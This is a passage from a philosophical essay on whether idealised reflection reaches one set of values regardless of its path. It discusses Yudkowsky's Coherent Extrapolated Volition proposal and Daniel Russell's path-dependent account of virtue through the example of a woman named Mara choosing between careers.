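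### Acting only where the endpoints agree

Another safeguard is to reflect along many routes and act only on the values their endpoints share. This is a rule of caution, so it doesn't assume that shared endpoints determine what is valuable. Mara can be confident about preventing torture, for example, because her possible later selves agree on it, and hold back where they disagree.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to humanity, proposing a goal for a future AI system far more intelligent than people. As LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes it, the system would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and "had grown up farther together", among other improvements, and look for where those desires converge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that the system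 would act only to the extent that most people, after these improvements, would predictably want the same things. For instance, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but they might agree on little else.

Yudkowsky uses three terms for ways in which a prediction about a person can be a poor guide to action:

- Spread is unpredictability about what the person would want. If Mara would end up with Singer's priorities on half her routes and Parfit's on the rest, her wishes about her career have a large spread.
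- Muddle is conflict within what the person would want. Pettigrew's Cheragh, who would regret either choice, is muddled about her novel.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the idealised wish to the person as she is now. It is short if Mara would agree as soon as someone pointed out a mistake, and very long for the galaxy-sized version of Carlsmith with his tiny mirror-like machines.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, large spread or muddle in people's wishes about a question weakens the case for acting on those wishes, and path dependence is one source of spread. He also wanted it to be easier for people's idealised wishes to stop the system from doing something than to make it do something, particularly when the people alive now couldn't understand why. That asymmetry would help in the example of Mara's sister. The last Mara might be able to warn the first Mara that she would regret a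 choice, but the last Mara would need a much stronger case to make her sacrifice her sister.

The rule keeps the accidental order of someone's reflection from deciding a contested question, provided that the predictions cover enough routes. But if Mara takes neither job because her endpoints disagree, both causes lose her help, which is worse by either standard than choosing the clinics that serve both. The rule works best when inaction is safe and someone can return to the question later.

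It also depends on whom the system counts and how much agreement it requires. Unanimity is as fragile among billions of people as it is among the endpoints one person might reach, while requiring only a bare majority may impose one group's values on nearly half of humanity. People can also grow up "farther together" in many ways, depending on who meets whom and who speaks first. After influencing one another, they may agree in every possible history, but on something different in each.

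If moral realism is true, the endpoints can also agree and all be mistaken. Mara starts every route with the same temperament and gaps in her experience, so she may always miss something that a person with a different start would notice.

### Building ideals from the paths available

All four safeguards involve at least some guesswork about a reflection that nobody can complete. The philosopher Daniel Russell starts from what people can do. His conference paper on Aristotle's ethics, *Putting Ideals in Their Place* (2016), contrasts two ways to think about improving one's character. One can first describe a perfectly virtuous person and then ask how to become like her, but a psychologist may reply that people can't become like her from where they are now. Or one can first ask how people are able to develop, and then which of those developments would be improvements.

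Russell calls the approach that begins with how people can feasibly develop "path-dependent". He means that an account of virtue should depend on the paths open to people, and he doesn't claim that different paths lead to different values. But his advice suits someone who doubts that she has a single endpoint, because she can follow it without knowing where she will finish. He compares the approach to that of a good coach, who looks at what the team can do and chooses the best play available instead of imagining the perfect play and trying to make the team run it.

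He thinks people acquire virtues much as they acquire skills, through guided practice. A new driver learns quickly because pressing the brake has an obvious and immediate result. Learning to be generous is harder, because Mara may lend money to a friend who goes away happy and still not know whether she has helped. But poets and painters also have to learn what makes work good while learning to produce it, and they do so by acquiring further skills, such as taking guidance, questioning their first reactions and learning what to ignore. Mara can practise all of these skills whichever book she reads first.

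In this approach, ideals have the smaller role of showing the direction of improvement. Russell's most useful ideal here is Aristotle's claim that having any virtue requires having them all, which Russell uses to test whether a change is an improvement. Someone who gives away more money but becomes less fair or less sensible about what helps has not become more generous in the sense that matters. By this test, Mara should worry if reading Parfit makes her care about future generations but also makes her indifferent to a neighbour in trouble, or if reading Singer makes her generous to strangers but careless of her promises.

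Curzer (2023) doubts that even this modest use of ideals is necessary. He argues that people can judge courage to be good and cowardice bad, and rank virtue above mere self-control and self-control above vice, without a standard of perfection. If he is right, Mara can compare the few next steps open to her without picturing a perfect moral thinker, so a dispute about what that thinker would value need not stop her.

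Neither philosopher's approach ensures that the two routes lead Mara to the same values. She could become fairer, braver and more perceptive on both routes, pass Russell's test at every stage, and still end up with different views about people who may never exist.
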